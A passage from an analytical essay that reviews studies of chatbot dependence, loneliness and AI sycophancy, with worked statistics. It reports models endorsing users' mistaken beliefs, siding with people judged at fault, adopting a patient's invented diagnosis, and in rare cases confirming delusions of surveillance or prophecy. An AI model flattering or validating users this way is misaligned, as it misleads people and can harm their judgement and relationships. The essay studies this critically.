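An older study shows that dependence and loneliness do not always go together. *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Problematic use correlated with both session length (r = 0.30) and frequency of use (r = 0.34). Loneliness correlated only weakly with session length (r = 0.10) and not significantly with frequency.

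The researchers then sorted respondents into seven clusters, placing each person in the one whose average profile was closest to theirs. The four most relevant clusters are below.

| Cluster | Share of sample | Use | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled Dependent | 18.32% | High | Below average | Among the two highest |
| Lonely Moderate | 13.61% | Average | High | Among the two highest |
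| Lonely Light | 14.60% | Average | High | Lower |
| Socially Challenged Frequent | 10.89% | Average frequency, short sessions | High | Lower |

The "fulfilled dependent" users used chatbots the most, and their use was among the most problematic, yet they kept up their friendships and said chatbots had improved their social lives. In two clusters of lonely people who wanted company from a chatbot, use was less problematic. Both results support the view that amount of use matters more than purpose. So does the later follow-up of Character.AI users, in which intensity of use predicted who stayed on the site, but a companionship motive did not.

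The "lonely moderate" users are harder to fit into this case. Their use was only average, but they scored about as high on problematic use as the fulfilled group, so something other than time must have mattered. They had poor social support and many came for comfort or company, as one would expect from the argument about lonely users. The survey can't show whether the fulfilled users stayed fulfilled or some later became lonely.

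The clusters also overlap too much to be treated as types of people. A silhouette score measures how much closer people are to members of their own cluster than to members of the nearest other one, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was −0.04, so a typical respondent fitted a neighbouring cluster about as well as their own. Some people are dependent without being lonely wherever the boundaries are drawn, but the 18.32% figure depends on those boundaries.

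### Assigning both purpose and amount

Kirk and colleagues kept the amount of use nearly constant and found more reliance with emotional topics. This is the best experimental evidence that purpose matters, though neither group used the model for work. The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues changed the amount of use instead, and reduced loneliness. But blocking an assistant removes every use of it, so the experiment doesn't show which use mattered.

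A trial could distinguish between all the views by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot for either work or company, and for a set amount of time, such as 10 or 60 minutes a day. Researchers would record traits such as anxiety and loneliness before assigning people to the four groups.

| If this matters most | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Work use | Task users become more reliant, especially at 60 minutes |
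| Companionship use | People assigned to company become more dependent, especially if lonely |
| Amount of use | The 60-minute groups become more dependent, by about as much for either purpose |
| Personal traits | The four groups differ little, and traits predict who becomes dependent |

The trial would have to be large. To test whether an extra 50 minutes does more harm with one purpose than the other, researchers have to compare two differences, each between two groups that each contain a quarter of the sample. The standard error of this comparison is twice as large as the standard error of the overall effect of time, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many people.

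It would also be hard to make an assigned hour of chatbot use resemble an hour that someone chose. A person who chats only because a study pays them may be bored after 15 minutes. Researchers could instead recruit people who already use a chatbot for an hour a day and limit half of them to 10 minutes, if they could keep that half from switching to another chatbot. That would test whether cutting down makes heavy users less dependent, but not whether heavy use made them dependent in the first place.

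## Whether work users and lonely users are separate groups

The claim assumes we can tell work users and lonely users apart. If task use makes people lonelier, some work users will become lonely users. If task use tends to turn into companionship, the same person could be a work user in January and a lonely user in June. The three views differ on how much this matters. People who blame work use can treat the analyst with her reports and the man with five evenings to fill as separate cases. Those who blame companionship would worry about the analyst only once she began to confide in the chatbot. If amount of use and personal traits matter most, the two may have been alike from the start.

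### Two weeks without AI

The best test so far of whether task use makes people lonelier is the deactivation experiment led by Dora Zhao at Stanford. Zhao, who had already helped study AI companions, told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that the effects of more mundane uses on well-being were still unsettled.

Between May and July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 306 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The one-day break made it harder for the comparison group to guess the study's aim and slant their answers. A browser extension enforced the break and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device, but the researchers could learn about the use of a rival assistant on a phone only if the participant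 reported it.

Zhao and colleagues reasoned that taking AI away should leave people lonelier if it frees up time they spend with friends, but should bring back some human contact if it replaces people they would otherwise have talked to. The results favoured the second explanation. The table shows how much more each outcome changed in the two-week group than in the one-day group, in standard deviations.

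| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the break | −0.10 | Yes (p = 0.03) |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No, but the gap grew |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after access returned | −0.16 | Yes (p = 0.02) |

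A drop of 0.10 standard deviations would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. General mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

The abstract states that the break increased the time people spent socialising, but the average difference between the groups over the two weeks was not significant. The evidence for an increase is that the difference grew by 0.024 standard deviations a day, or about 0.3 over the whole period.

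The lasting drop in loneliness is harder to explain. If loneliness fell because people had no AI to turn to, it should have started to rise again once they had it back. They may have kept asking other people, or continued to use AI less. The later estimate is larger than the earlier one, but both are too imprecise to show that the effect grew.

### Asking people instead

According to Zhao and colleagues, general-purpose assistants can displace everyday contact with other people even when nobody uses them for company. When the researchers blocked AI, some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Before the analyst started asking the chatbot how to lay out a table, she might have asked a colleague, and they might have ended up talking about the weekend. Unlike the man with five evenings to fill, she hasn't turned down an invitation, and she may never have thought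 of those questions as part of her social life.

The direct evidence for this mechanism is thin. At the end of the break, the two-week group described in their own words how their social interactions had changed, and the researchers used software to sort the answers by theme. Of these answers, 41.5% mentioned improvement, 42.3% mentioned little or no change, and only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. That last figure is about 20 people if all 263 who finished the break gave one answer each.

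The true share could be higher, since the question was about social life in general and people may not count asking a colleague a question as part of it. But participants gave other reasons too. They described seeking more interaction with others in 18.8% of answers, having more free time or fewer distractions from their devices in 9.2%, and feeling more present in conversation in 8.5%. A break from any absorbing website might have some of these effects. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media also did more with others offline.

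An exploratory analysis linked the drop in loneliness to changes in social life one week into the break. The indirect effect was −0.025 through time spent socialising, about a quarter of the overall drop, and −0.054 through satisfaction with it, about half. These estimates come from separate models and can't be added together. People weren't randomly assigned to socialise more, so anyone who was becoming less lonely for some other reason would also have contributed to these figures.

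Another surprising result is that working time did not change. If AI had been saving people time, losing it should have meant longer hours or less finished work. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* notes that the study did not establish whether the quality or quantity of work changed. The participants may therefore have made time for the extra contact by getting less done in the same hours.

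### Dependence among people who stopped

The experiment was mainly about loneliness, but parts of it bear on dependence. Of the people in the two-week group who finished, 81% stayed off AI assistants for the full two weeks, with an $80 bonus at stake. Most of these work users could therefore stop when paid to. The other 49 people used an assistant at least once, which could be a sign of dependence or could just mean they had a deadline.

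Two weeks after the break, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group (β = −0.43), but their ChatGPT records don't clearly support this. The 172 people in the two-week group who shared their records spent an average of 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT over a fortnight than before the experiment, or about five minutes less a day. This change did not differ significantly from the one-day group's (p = 0.80).

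Some of the mismatch may arise because the records cover only ChatGPT and only the people who agreed to share them. Participants may also have given the answers they thought a successful break should produce. If so, they could have done the same for the questions about loneliness, where the effect is much smaller than the effect on self-reported use.

Problematic use had fallen in both groups by the follow-up, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.08). So there is no clear evidence that two weeks away reduces problematic use more than a single day does.

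The benefit of the break did not depend on how much time people normally spent with AI each day (β = 0.002). It did depend on how long they had had a ChatGPT account (β = −0.109, p = 0.02). For someone whose account was one standard deviation older than average, the expected change in loneliness was

−0.099 − 0.109 ≈ −0.21,

while for someone whose account was newer than average by the same amount it was

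−0.099 + 0.109 ≈ +0.01.

On these figures, newer users gained nothing from stopping. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years, which fits the argument that practical reliance builds up slowly. A gradual build-up would also help explain why month-long chatbot trials find so little change in loneliness.

The result for daily time is some evidence against the view that amount of use matters most. However, everyone in the study used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and people are poor judges of their own screen time, so a real effect could have gone undetected. Account age is also hard to interpret because people chose when to sign up, and early users may differ from later ones in their jobs or in how readily they replace a colleague with software.

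### How much weight the experiment can bear

Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, but the effect they found was a third of that size. If the reported p-value is two-sided, the plausible range for the drop in loneliness runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations, so the true effect could be close to zero. They also changed their main analysis after registering their plan. The original method gave estimates of similar size and direction, which supports the size of the effect but doesn't remove the uncertainty.

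Dropout was uneven too, with 85.9% of the two-week group completing the final survey compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. The pay may explain this, since the bonus for a one-day break was only $5.71. It means that roughly 14% of the two-week finishers (11.7 out of every 85.9) are people who would probably have left had they been in the other group. Suppose the break itself did nothing. For these extra finishers to produce the whole result, their loneliness would have to have fallen further than everyone else's by about

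0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 0.7 standard deviations.

That would be a large change in two weeks, so dropout alone probably doesn't explain the finding. Zhao and colleagues also reweighted the data to adjust for dropout and got similar estimates.

The sample is a more serious limitation for the question of dependence. Participants had to accept $40 a week to give up AI. A programmer who would lose a day's work every week without it would refuse, and so might someone who can't face an evening without talking to ChatGPT. The experiment therefore left out many of the people the dispute is about. A break might help them more than others if AI has replaced more of their contact with people, or it might make them miserable. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and only 1,250 met all the criteria, which also included using Chrome.

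The extension blocked social use too, so the best test of task use would include only the 126 people who had never used AI for social purposes. But the standard error for a group that small would be about 0.10, as large as the effect, so the test could easily miss a real drop in loneliness.

The experiment makes it more likely than not that everyday use of AI assistants leaves established users slightly lonelier. The effect is too small to turn many work users into lonely people within weeks, but it could matter more over years. Folk and Dunn found that lonely people went on to use chatbots more for social purposes, so the effect might reinforce itself. Nobody has yet followed the same people from task use to loneliness and then to seeking company from a chatbot.

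### Heavy users who also look for company

Work users and companionship users could overlap even if using AI for tasks made nobody lonelier. Before their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants about their AI use over the past year. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% who did so daily. Of that third, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. A study that recruits lonely users from companion apps will therefore miss most people who turn to AI for company.

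The finding that heavy AI users were 11 times more likely to have sought this kind of support comes from a logistic regression, and the figure appears to be an odds ratio. Odds ratios overstate the difference in likelihood when the behaviour is common. If 10% of light users had sought support, their odds would be 1 to 9. Heavy users' odds would be 11 times higher, at 11 to 9, which means 55% of them would have sought support. They would then be 5.5 times as likely as light users to have done so, which is still a large difference.

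The regression also controlled for people's emotional and social health, so the link isn't simply due to heavy users being more depressed or lonely. But the link may be partly circular, because someone who talks to ChatGPT every night for company is a heavy user for that reason. The survey found that heavy use and companionship use often go together, but it can't show how many people who use AI heavily for their jobs also look to it for company.

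In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 people. On average, people used ChatGPT more for productivity and Replika more for social purposes, but some used Replika as a writing assistant and some confided in ChatGPT. In earlier research that Manoli and colleagues review, around a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion, and around a tenth of Replika users used it for practical purposes.

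Even asking people for their main purpose doesn't separate the two groups cleanly. In the Character.AI survey, first posted as *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8% of people gave companionship as their main purpose, but 46.8% of the rest also described their chatbot in terms of companionship. Roughly four in five of the people who described a companion had therefore come mainly for something else. Many of them presumably came for entertainment, so this is better evidence that stated purposes are unreliable than it is evidence about work users.

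### Relationships that began with a task

Following the same people over time better shows whether one use grows into another. When Zhang and colleagues returned to Character.AI users after about a year, 331 were still using chatbots and had described their relationship with them both times. The number who described it in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217, or from 52% to 66%. Descriptions that mixed several kinds of use rose from 153 to 180. "Tool, assistant, and system" remained one of the two most common categories, falling only from 43.8% to 40.5%, so most of these people seem to have begun using chatbots for companionship while still using them as tools. The 331 exclude people who lost interest and left, which makes a deepening relationship look more typical than it is.

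On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members, some people describe romances with chatbots that began with work use. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts. Only 16.7% of the posts explained how the relationship began.

| How the relationship began | Share of all posts |
|---|---|
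| Unintentionally | 10.2% |
| – through productivity use | 6.6% |
| – through entertainment | 1.8% |
| – through general curiosity | 1.5% |
| Intentionally | 6.5% |
| – looking for a relationship | 2.3% |
| – to ease loneliness | 1.2% |
| – for therapeutic support | 1.1% |

In their overview, Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute the whole 10.2% to productivity use, but their detailed breakdown gives 6.6%. The 6.6% is about 100 posts, or 40% of those that gave an origin, while about 18 posts gave loneliness as the reason. Members mentioned relationships with ChatGPT far more often than with Replika (36.7% against 1.6%), although Replika users have their own forum.

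Members have a reason to tell the story this way, because a relationship that grew out of a shared writing project is easier to defend than one they went looking for. Outsiders often assume that members are lonely or desperate, and many members introduce themselves by denying it. "I'm not lonely. I have a family, hobbies, social connections," one wrote. Yet 12.2% of posts reported reduced loneliness, so some members may have been lonelier when they started than their accounts suggest. The classification is also rough, since a second language model agreed with the first only moderately.

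Interviews in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) show how such a change can happen. One participant created a character to help with a new job in healthcare. They talked every day, the conversation drifted away from work, and the participant said that "at one point, I started calling her a friend." Another began by asking for things like a cookie recipe and ended up with several assistants sharing their "emotional workload". Others moved away from companionship use. One had used a therapeutic chat every day for six months to analyse social interactions, and then found they no longer needed it.

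These people all became companionship users, at least for a time. Measuring how often task use leads to companionship would require starting with task users. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) comes closer, because it began with about 4.5 million ordinary conversations from April 2025. It classed 2.9% as affective, meaning that people came with emotional or psychological needs, and fewer than 0.5% as companionship or roleplay. Longer conversations that began as coaching or counselling "occasionally morph into companionship", but Anthropic gives no rate. These people had also come with a personal problem, so their conversations don't show work use turning into companionship.

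The method would tend to miss cases where someone's use began with work and then changed. Anthropic first removed conversations whose main purpose was to produce content, such as cover letters and business documents. If someone spent an hour on a cover letter and then ten minutes on how worthless unemployment made her feel, the whole conversation could have been dropped. Anthropic's *Appendix* to the study (2025) describes how a single conversation about a difficult situation at work might include advice on handling a colleague, coaching on promotion and a discussion of burnout. The researchers also did not follow individual users, so they can't tell whether someone who first came for help with a spreadsheet later returned for company.

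How much such changes matter to the claim depends on when researchers sort people into groups. In an invented example, 1,000 people start using a chatbot for tasks and 50 start using one for company. Of the task users, 20 later turn to it for company and become emotionally dependent, and another 10 become dependent while using it only for tasks. Of the 50 who started for company, 15 become dependent.

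| Researchers sort people by | Dependent task users | Dependent companionship users |
|---|---|---|
| What they first used it for | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| What they use it for now | 10 of 980 (1%) | 35 of 70 (50%) |

In a forum for dependent users, two-thirds of the members (30 of 45) would have started with tasks, even though a person who started out wanting company was ten times as likely to become dependent. A one-off survey of current use would make task use look safer than it was, because the 20 people who drifted from tasks to companionship would be counted as companionship users. The Reddit posts have the first problem and most surveys of companionship have the second, so the two sources could point to different origins of dependence while describing the same people.

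## Where sycophancy does most harm

Sycophancy may help explain why some people who start by using a chatbot for tasks end up confiding in it. It could feed dependence in two ways. People enjoy being told they are right, so they may come back for more, which could lead to emotional dependence or problematic use. Being told they are right also makes them more confident, so they may stop checking what the chatbot tells them, which leads to over-reliance.

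A chatbot's mistakes are usually easier to discover in work than in personal advice. Suppose a woman asks whether she was right to walk out of her sister's wedding. If the chatbot says yes, she feels better at once, and nothing that happens afterwards is likely to prove it wrong. An analyst also likes to hear that her spreadsheet formula is correct, but only until the totals fail to add up. So a sycophantic chatbot should attract people who want support and annoy people who want a working spreadsheet, provided the latter discover the mistake.

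### Three weeks of personal advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, ran five experiments with 3,075 adults in the United States, using two main versions of GPT-4o. They instructed the sycophantic version to support the user's views. They gave the neutral version no such instruction and, because language models tend to agree by default, also had the model remove any remaining affirmation from its replies.

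In the first experiment, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much they would value each of four kinds of support, either from someone close to them or from a chatbot. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two versions and rated the support they got. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations (*d*).

| Kind of support | Valued more from people than from AI | Sycophantic version rated above neutral |
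|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do next | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (advice, new perspectives) | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

Sycophancy therefore added most of what people hope to get from friends and family, but did not detectably make the advice more useful. In the third experiment, 592 people talked to one of the versions and then thought about discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to work harder to be understood (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26).

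The fourth experiment lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people, recruited to match the US census on age, gender and ethnicity. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned each person a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations on personal topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user had done something unwise or was considering it, because uncritical support is most likely to do harm in those cases.

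Each week, participants rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their chatbot and how inclined they were to take it to people close to them. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). By the end, participants with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family.

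They were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (*d* = 0.20), but they did not spend detectably less time with other people (*d* = −0.03). The man with five evenings to fill would still see his friends on three of them but enjoy their company slightly less, which differs from the displacement that would worry him.

Ibrahim and colleagues trace part of the drop in satisfaction to how well people felt the chatbot understood them compared with other people. People with the neutral version felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, while for people with the sycophantic version the difference was only 0.13. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop. The researchers did not randomly assign how understood people felt, so something else could have affected both that feeling and satisfaction. They did test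 one alternative explanation, that people thought worse of whoever they had complained about. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more.

These effects are small. A difference of 0.20 would put the average person with the sycophantic version at about the 42nd percentile of people with the neutral one. The satisfaction measure was also exploratory, although the researchers had registered it in advance. Both figures compare two chatbots, so they measure the effect of affirmation, not of asking a chatbot for advice. The researchers did not measure distress at losing the chatbot, so the experiment shows only a change in where people take their problems, which may be a step towards emotional dependence but is not dependence itself.

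Sycophancy did not affect participants more strongly if they had weaker social networks, were more agreeable, or trusted AI more at the start. This is some evidence against the idea that lonely users are the most susceptible, but the strength of a person's social network is not a measure of loneliness, and differences between subgroups are hard to detect.

The fifth experiment tested whether people would choose affirmation. Each of 500 people had short, unlabelled conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third or so expected if style made no difference. People who chose it tended to say it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

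### Arguments with other people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how affirmation affects people in conflict with someone else. They first found that eleven widely used models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who was at fault in a dispute. Readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

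They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight exchanges with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also rated themselves 0.61 points (13%) more likely to use the chatbot for similar questions. In the experiments with invented conflicts, participants wrote a message to the other person. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after reading a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

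Making the reply's tone warmer or more mechanical did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Neither did telling them that a person had written it, although they trusted the advice less when they thought it came from a machine.

The comparison in Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) may overstate the effect of sycophancy. They told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the gap could therefore come from people softening after the second chatbot criticized them. When Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot as the comparison, sycophancy did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral condition but found that people often took neutral replies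 as approval.

The word "dependence" in the paper's title also overstates what the experiments measured, which was trust and the intention to return after one conversation. Both are relevant, since trust in the chatbot was associated with emotional dependence in the four-week ChatGPT trial, but someone can plan to ask a chatbot again without needing it.

### Debugging with an agreeable assistant

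The clearest experiment on work is small. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates two programs that trained machine-learning models, and planted four errors in each program. The students knew the basics but were not experts. They wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix each program with a chatbot. One chatbot endorsed their mistaken theories and the other corrected them. Every student used both, one for each program.

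Students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement in the model's performance with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They brought mistaken theories to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both about equally. But they over-relied on the sycophantic chatbot in 47.4% of their interactions with it, compared with 3% for the corrective one. In a typical case, a student asked about the wrong problem, the chatbot agreed and wrote irrelevant code, and the student spent several turns trying to make the code run.

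Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable. Some saw that they had done worse but blamed their own questions. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. So sycophancy made them rely too much on the chatbot without making them like it more. In the experiments on personal advice, by contrast, sycophancy made people want to use the chatbot again.

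Frequent chatbot users were less affected. Bo and colleagues scored students' beliefs about the errors from −100 to 100, giving more weight to confident answers. Sycophancy lowered the score by 21.58 points among less frequent users, but the interaction with frequent use was 17.15 points in the other direction, which leaves

−21.58 + 17.15 ≈ −4.4 points

for frequent users. Only nine of the 24 students used chatbots less than daily, so this difference depends on very few people. There was also no group without a chatbot. The experiment shows that an agreeable assistant is much worse than a corrective one for beginners, but they might have done no better alone.

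### How agreement creates false confidence

A chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false if it chooses examples to fit a user's theory and the user takes them for a fair sample. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe how this could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence.

They tested this with a game in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. Suppose that 100 possible sequences fit the true rule and 10 of them also fit the narrow one (the counts are invented). If a chatbot offers 8-10-12, a user who thinks it picked the sequence at random would calculate that this had a 1 in 10 chance under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under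 the true one. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the narrow rule go up by a factor of

(1/10) / (1/100) = 10.

If she began with even odds, she is now 91% sure of the wrong rule, and after a second such example she is 99% sure. If the chatbot had picked at random from examples that fit the true rule, nine in ten would have disproved her theory.

Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play three rounds of the game with GPT-5.1. Of those whose chatbot showed unbiased examples, 29.5% found the rule. With ordinary GPT-5.1, given no instructions about which examples to choose, only 5.9% did. That was no better than the 8.4% among people whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses, and confidence rose by a similar amount in both groups. Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples, since 11.8% succeeded with a version told to be enthusiastic and make users feel clever.

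The game is artificial, but it resembles some ordinary work. If the analyst suspects that customers are leaving because of prices and asks a chatbot for examples, she may get a list of accurate examples about prices. Checking each one would not reveal that the list leaves out customers who left for other reasons.

### Evidence that people can discount flattery

The largest experiment on decisions suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 people decisions drawn from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting a company's earnings, estimating a tax bill and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then decided, either without AI or after chatting with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, in either an ordinary or a more sycophantic version.

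In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Of the 249 researchers they had asked to predict this result, 82.3% expected the two sides to move apart, as would happen if sycophancy pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. The chatbot also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations.

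The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it did not leave them further apart than having no chatbot did. People found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. People who used AI at least weekly moved towards each other more than infrequent users did. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users expect some flattery and discount it, so only an unusual amount misleads them.

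These results fit with those of Batista and Griffiths better than they first appear to, because the two studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, while Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with one that gave unbiased examples. A mildly sycophantic adviser can be worse than an honest one but still better than none, because it provides facts and some counterarguments. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also faced unfamiliar problems and had little pride at stake, so the woman who walked out of her sister's wedding may find it harder than they did to discount being told she was right.

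The experiments also produced different results on whether people want more flattery. Participants preferred the sycophantic version in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment on personal problems, but liked extra sycophancy less in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on economic decisions. The difference may be due to the subject or to the versions being compared. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophancy with a version that had almost no affirmation, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann added more to a chatbot that already had plenty. People may like about as much sycophancy as ordinary chatbots provide.

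### Medicine and the limits of expertise

Researchers have studied medical sycophancy mostly by testing models without human users. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested nine models as doctors, with another model playing a patient who had a mistaken belief about the diagnosis. In one example, the doctor model had the right diagnosis until the patient mentioned "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had made up, and one turn later the model put that disease at the top of its list.

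A real doctor would be expected to catch that, but more plausible errors are harder to catch. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then saw an AI system's answers with their sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and they corrected almost five answers for every right answer they changed to a wrong one. The system was not sycophantic, since it did not adapt to what the physicians thought, but the study is relevant because it tested whether experts can reject wrong advice.

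Doctors who had first answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did. Doctors who were already unsure may have been quicker to see support in a source, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. Still, expertise alone was not enough protection, and a sycophantic system could make matters worse by finding sources for whatever the doctor already believed.

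### How often it happens in real conversations

Experiments can show how sycophancy affects people but not how often they encounter it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives some rates for one product. Researchers at the company examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user. In about 6%, users asked for personal guidance, meaning advice on what to do in their own lives. The researchers then used another model to assess whether Claude was willing to disagree, hold its position and keep its praise in proportion.

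Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they produced

0.12 × 25 = 3

of the 9 sycophantic conversations in every 100, or a third of the total. In the remaining 88 conversations, the rate was about 6 in 88, or 7%.

Part of the reason is that people push back against Claude more when discussing relationships, in 21% of these conversations compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the guidance conversations with pushback, double the rate in those without. It also has only the user's side of the story. Typical failures included agreeing that a partner was at fault and helping someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

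Anthropic used these patterns to train later models. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, on a test made up of conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. The spring figures may therefore be too high for current models, although a test built from past failures can't show how much the everyday rate has fallen.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar difference between topics in their study of disempowerment. Conversations about relationships carried a moderate or severe risk far more often than those about software. These ratings required more than ordinary sycophancy. They rated the risk to the user's view of reality as mild if Claude merely let a mistaken statistic pass, moderate if it endorsed a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or invented information.

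In moderate and severe distortions of reality, Claude most often misled users by endorsing what they already believed, and less often by being falsely precise or making up facts. The beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt. In the worst cases, Claude told people that their families or intelligence agencies were watching them, or that they were prophets, and many of these users returned with larger claims after each confirmation. Severe distortions appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In 0.048%, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief and acted on it, though this figure excludes people who never came back to mention what they had done.

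Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe risk. These ratings come only from people who chose to give feedback, but they fit the choices people made in the experiments on personal advice. Developers who train a model on such ratings can make it more sycophantic.

### Rate against volume

Sycophancy is more common in personal conversations, but people have far fewer of them. Take 1,000 conversations, of which a share *s* is personal. If a fraction *p* of the personal conversations is sycophantic, and a fraction *t* of the rest, then personal use produces more cases only if

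1,000 × *s* × *p* > 1,000 × (1 − *s*) × *t*,

or

*t* < *sp* / (1 − *s*).

In the largest count of ChatGPT use, 19 in every 1,000 conversations (1.9%) were about relationships or personal reflection. At Anthropic's 25% sycophancy rate for relationship conversations, about 4.75 of those 19 would be sycophantic. The other 981 would include fewer sycophantic conversations only if their rate were below about 0.48%. The table repeats the calculation with two alternatives to the 1.9% share.

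| Personal conversations in 1,000 | Sycophancy rate | Personal cases | Break-even rate for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (relationships and reflection, ChatGPT count) | 25% | 4.75 | 0.48% |
| 32 (the same category, Zhao and colleagues' sample) | 25% | 8.0 | 0.83% |
| 60 (all personal guidance, Claude) | 9% | 5.4 | 0.57% |

Personal use would therefore produce more cases of sycophancy only if sycophancy occurred in no more than about one in 120 to 200 other conversations. The first two rows apply Claude's rate to ChatGPT, whose rate may differ, and some of the "other" conversations are small talk or fiction, not tasks.

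Nobody has published the everyday rate for tasks. Benchmarks offer a rough guide. Batista and Griffiths cite tests by Fanous and colleagues on medical and mathematical questions, in which models went from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. If users argued for something false in one task conversation out of 20, the rate would be about

0.05 × 14.7% ≈ 0.7%,

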